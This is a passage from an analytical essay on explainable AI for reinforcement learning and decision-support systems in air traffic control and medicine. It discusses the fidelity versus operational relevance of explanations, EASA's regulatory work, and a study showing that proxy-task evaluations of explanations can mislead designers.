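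The field has followed this advice only in part. Saulières describes a 2024 benchmark that scores feature importance methods on fidelity, stability and computing time, which at least makes them comparable. Later user studies, such as those with Pac-Man agents, mostly found that saliency maps taught viewers little, yet most of the feature importance methods in Saulières's survey produce them. SAFE-RL tests cause and effect by running the agent on every altered image, but a saliency map determines which changes it is likely to try. If the map doesn't highlight the reason for a decision, SAFE-RL may find and present some other change that alters the decision.

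### True of the model, useless to the controller

An explanation can pass every fidelity test and still concern things an operator has no use for. ARTIMATION, the project behind the heat map and the storyboard, also included a study of take-off delays. Its model learned from examples to predict how late a flight would leave, so this was supervised learning rather than RL. According to Fennedy and colleagues, controllers saw the predictions explained with SHAP, LIME and DALEX. Each tool produced a chart with red bars for factors that increased the delay, green for those that reduced it, and a blue bar for the result.

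The controllers found DALEX the most usable and preferred it. But they criticised all three because the factors in the charts lacked operational relevance.

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the operator. In an invented example, a chart breaks a predicted delay of 14 minutes into an average of 8, plus 4 for the hour of the day and 3 for the day of the week, minus 1 for the length of the route. The chart may describe the model perfectly, but a controller can't change the day of the week. The controller wants to know whether the crew is late or the departure queue is growing, because those affect what to do next.

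A better chart would not solve this, because any chart can only draw on the inputs the designers chose for the model. Similarly, if an RL agent's state consists only of positions and velocities, no method can attribute its actions to a pilot's request or a closed runway. Intensive care doctors had the same problem when they looked for a measurement that the display did not include.

Fennedy and colleagues therefore want designers to begin with the goals of the people who will use the explanation. They cite a review of air traffic research which found that researchers often choose the form of explanations by intuition alone. Starting with users seems right, but it can make an explanation less faithful to the model. If designers remove the day of the week from the chart because controllers find it irrelevant, but the model still depends on it, the chart omits a factor that affects the model's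 output. The honest remedy is to change the model's inputs and accept that the model may become less accurate, which is much more work than redesigning a display.

### Whom the explanation is for

A developer would want to know that the delay model depends heavily on the day of the week, because this might indicate a fault in the data. Designers and operators therefore disagree partly because they need explanations for different purposes, which is why EASA, the aviation regulator, separates operational from development explainability in its guidance on machine learning.

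EASA's definition of explainability, which Fennedy and colleagues quote, requires information to be understandable, reliable and relevant, with a suitable level of detail and at a suitable time. Most scores cover less than this. Fidelity bears on reliability, and sparsity perhaps on the level of detail. Designers cannot calculate from the agent whether a controller will understand an explanation, find it relevant and receive it in time, because that depends on the controller and the traffic.

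Formal rules are now starting to replace the guidance. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this as the first step in the rulemaking, with three months for comments. The framework covers explainability and human oversight, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, and a second proposal is to connect it with existing aviation regulations. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains. If those requirements include evidence from operators, designers would have a reason to collect it.

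### Predicting the AI is not the same as using it

Designers who do recruit participants often give them an easier task than the real one. In many of the experiments with games and driving, people predicted what an agent would do next, as a proxy task for the decisions they would make with the agent's help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether proxy tasks are a good substitute for real decisions.

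Their participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each, the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, gave an answer with one of two kinds of explanation: four photographs of meals it had identified as similar, or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

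In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 different people made their own decisions. Of these, 65 saw the AI's advice with explanations, 19 saw the advice alone, and 18 had no help.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Deciding with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust with similar meals (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredients (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.68 |
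| Preferred explanation | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct with similar meals | 64% | 78% when the AI was right, 63% when it was wrong |
| Correct with ingredients | 64% | 81% when the AI was right, 48% when it was wrong |

In the prediction experiment, people preferred to see similar meals, and accuracy did not differ between the two explanations. When people made the decisions themselves, they trusted and preferred the list of ingredients, although it left them significantly worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A designer who had run only the prediction experiment would have expected the opposite preference and missed this difference in performance. Ratings also failed to match accuracy in the experiments with games and behaviour among the intensive care doctors, but here people gave higher ratings to the more dangerous explanation.

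Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the preference reverses because the two tasks take different amounts of effort. To predict what the AI will do, people have to study its explanation, so they prefer the one that is easier to study. When they only have to make a decision, they can accept the AI's advice without studying the explanation, and a list of ingredients may then seem convincing even though nobody has checked it.

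Explanations raised overall accuracy from 68 percent with advice alone to 74 percent, but people would have scored 75 percent by accepting every answer. The paper does not report how often people with advice alone caught the AI's errors, so we cannot tell from it whether either explanation helped people catch them.

The differences in trust are small, and the comparison is between two experiments with different participants. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A greater limitation is that judging a plate of food is a single decision with a known answer. An agent that controls traffic makes a series of decisions, and predicting its next action may be more useful to someone who has to take over from it. The food task was also an online quiz, which is itself only a proxy for real decisions such as those made in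 a hospital. The experiment does not prove that prediction tests give misleading results for RL agents, but anyone who relies on these tests ought to show that the results are not misleading.

In a smaller study by the same team, eleven people made the same decisions about meals while describing their thoughts. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations seems to have made them pay closer attention, which raises a doubt about think-aloud research. The 24 clinicians who thought aloud about sepsis treatment may likewise have examined the agent's reasons more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

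### Explanations that operators ignore

Designers can answer some of these objections, because an explanation can be useful even if no operator ever looks at it. Hickling and colleagues suggest using explanations after an accident to find the fault, which could prevent another accident or help settle an insurance claim. Developers can also use them for debugging. Neither use depends on a controller having time to read a saliency map during a conflict.

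The reply is strongest for debugging, because developers can test an explanation before they believe it, as Atrey and colleagues recommend for saliency maps. The tree that agrees with the agent 98 percent of the time can mislead a controller, but a developer can find the dangerous fault by listing the two cases where they disagree. Developers can also discard any counterfactual image that fails to change the agent's action. With SAFE-RL in Ms. Pacman, this would leave more than half of the questions unanswered, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous in a laboratory.

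Designers who give this reply still need to test their explanations on people, because the claim that an explanation helps developers find faults is also a claim about people. The evidence for that claim comes from a few very small studies. Fidelity shows only that an explanation contains the relevant information, not that developers will find it. Samadi and colleagues present their method as useful to both developers and drivers, but they tested it with neither group.

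When auditors investigate a collision that an agent and its supervisor failed to prevent, they need to know both why the agent acted as it did and what the supervisor expected it to do. A faithful explanation produced afterwards can show only why the agent acted. To learn what the supervisor expected, auditors also need a record of what was on the screen at the time, including any simplified or mistaken explanation the supervisor relied on.

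The reply also limits what designers can promise. SAFE-RL refers in its introduction to enabling human operators to intervene, and in its conclusion to explaining policies to users. A designer who defends explanations only as aids to debugging and audit has given up that claim, and so has no reason to show them to operators. The explanations can stay in the developer's tools and the accident log, where they don't distract anyone from the traffic.
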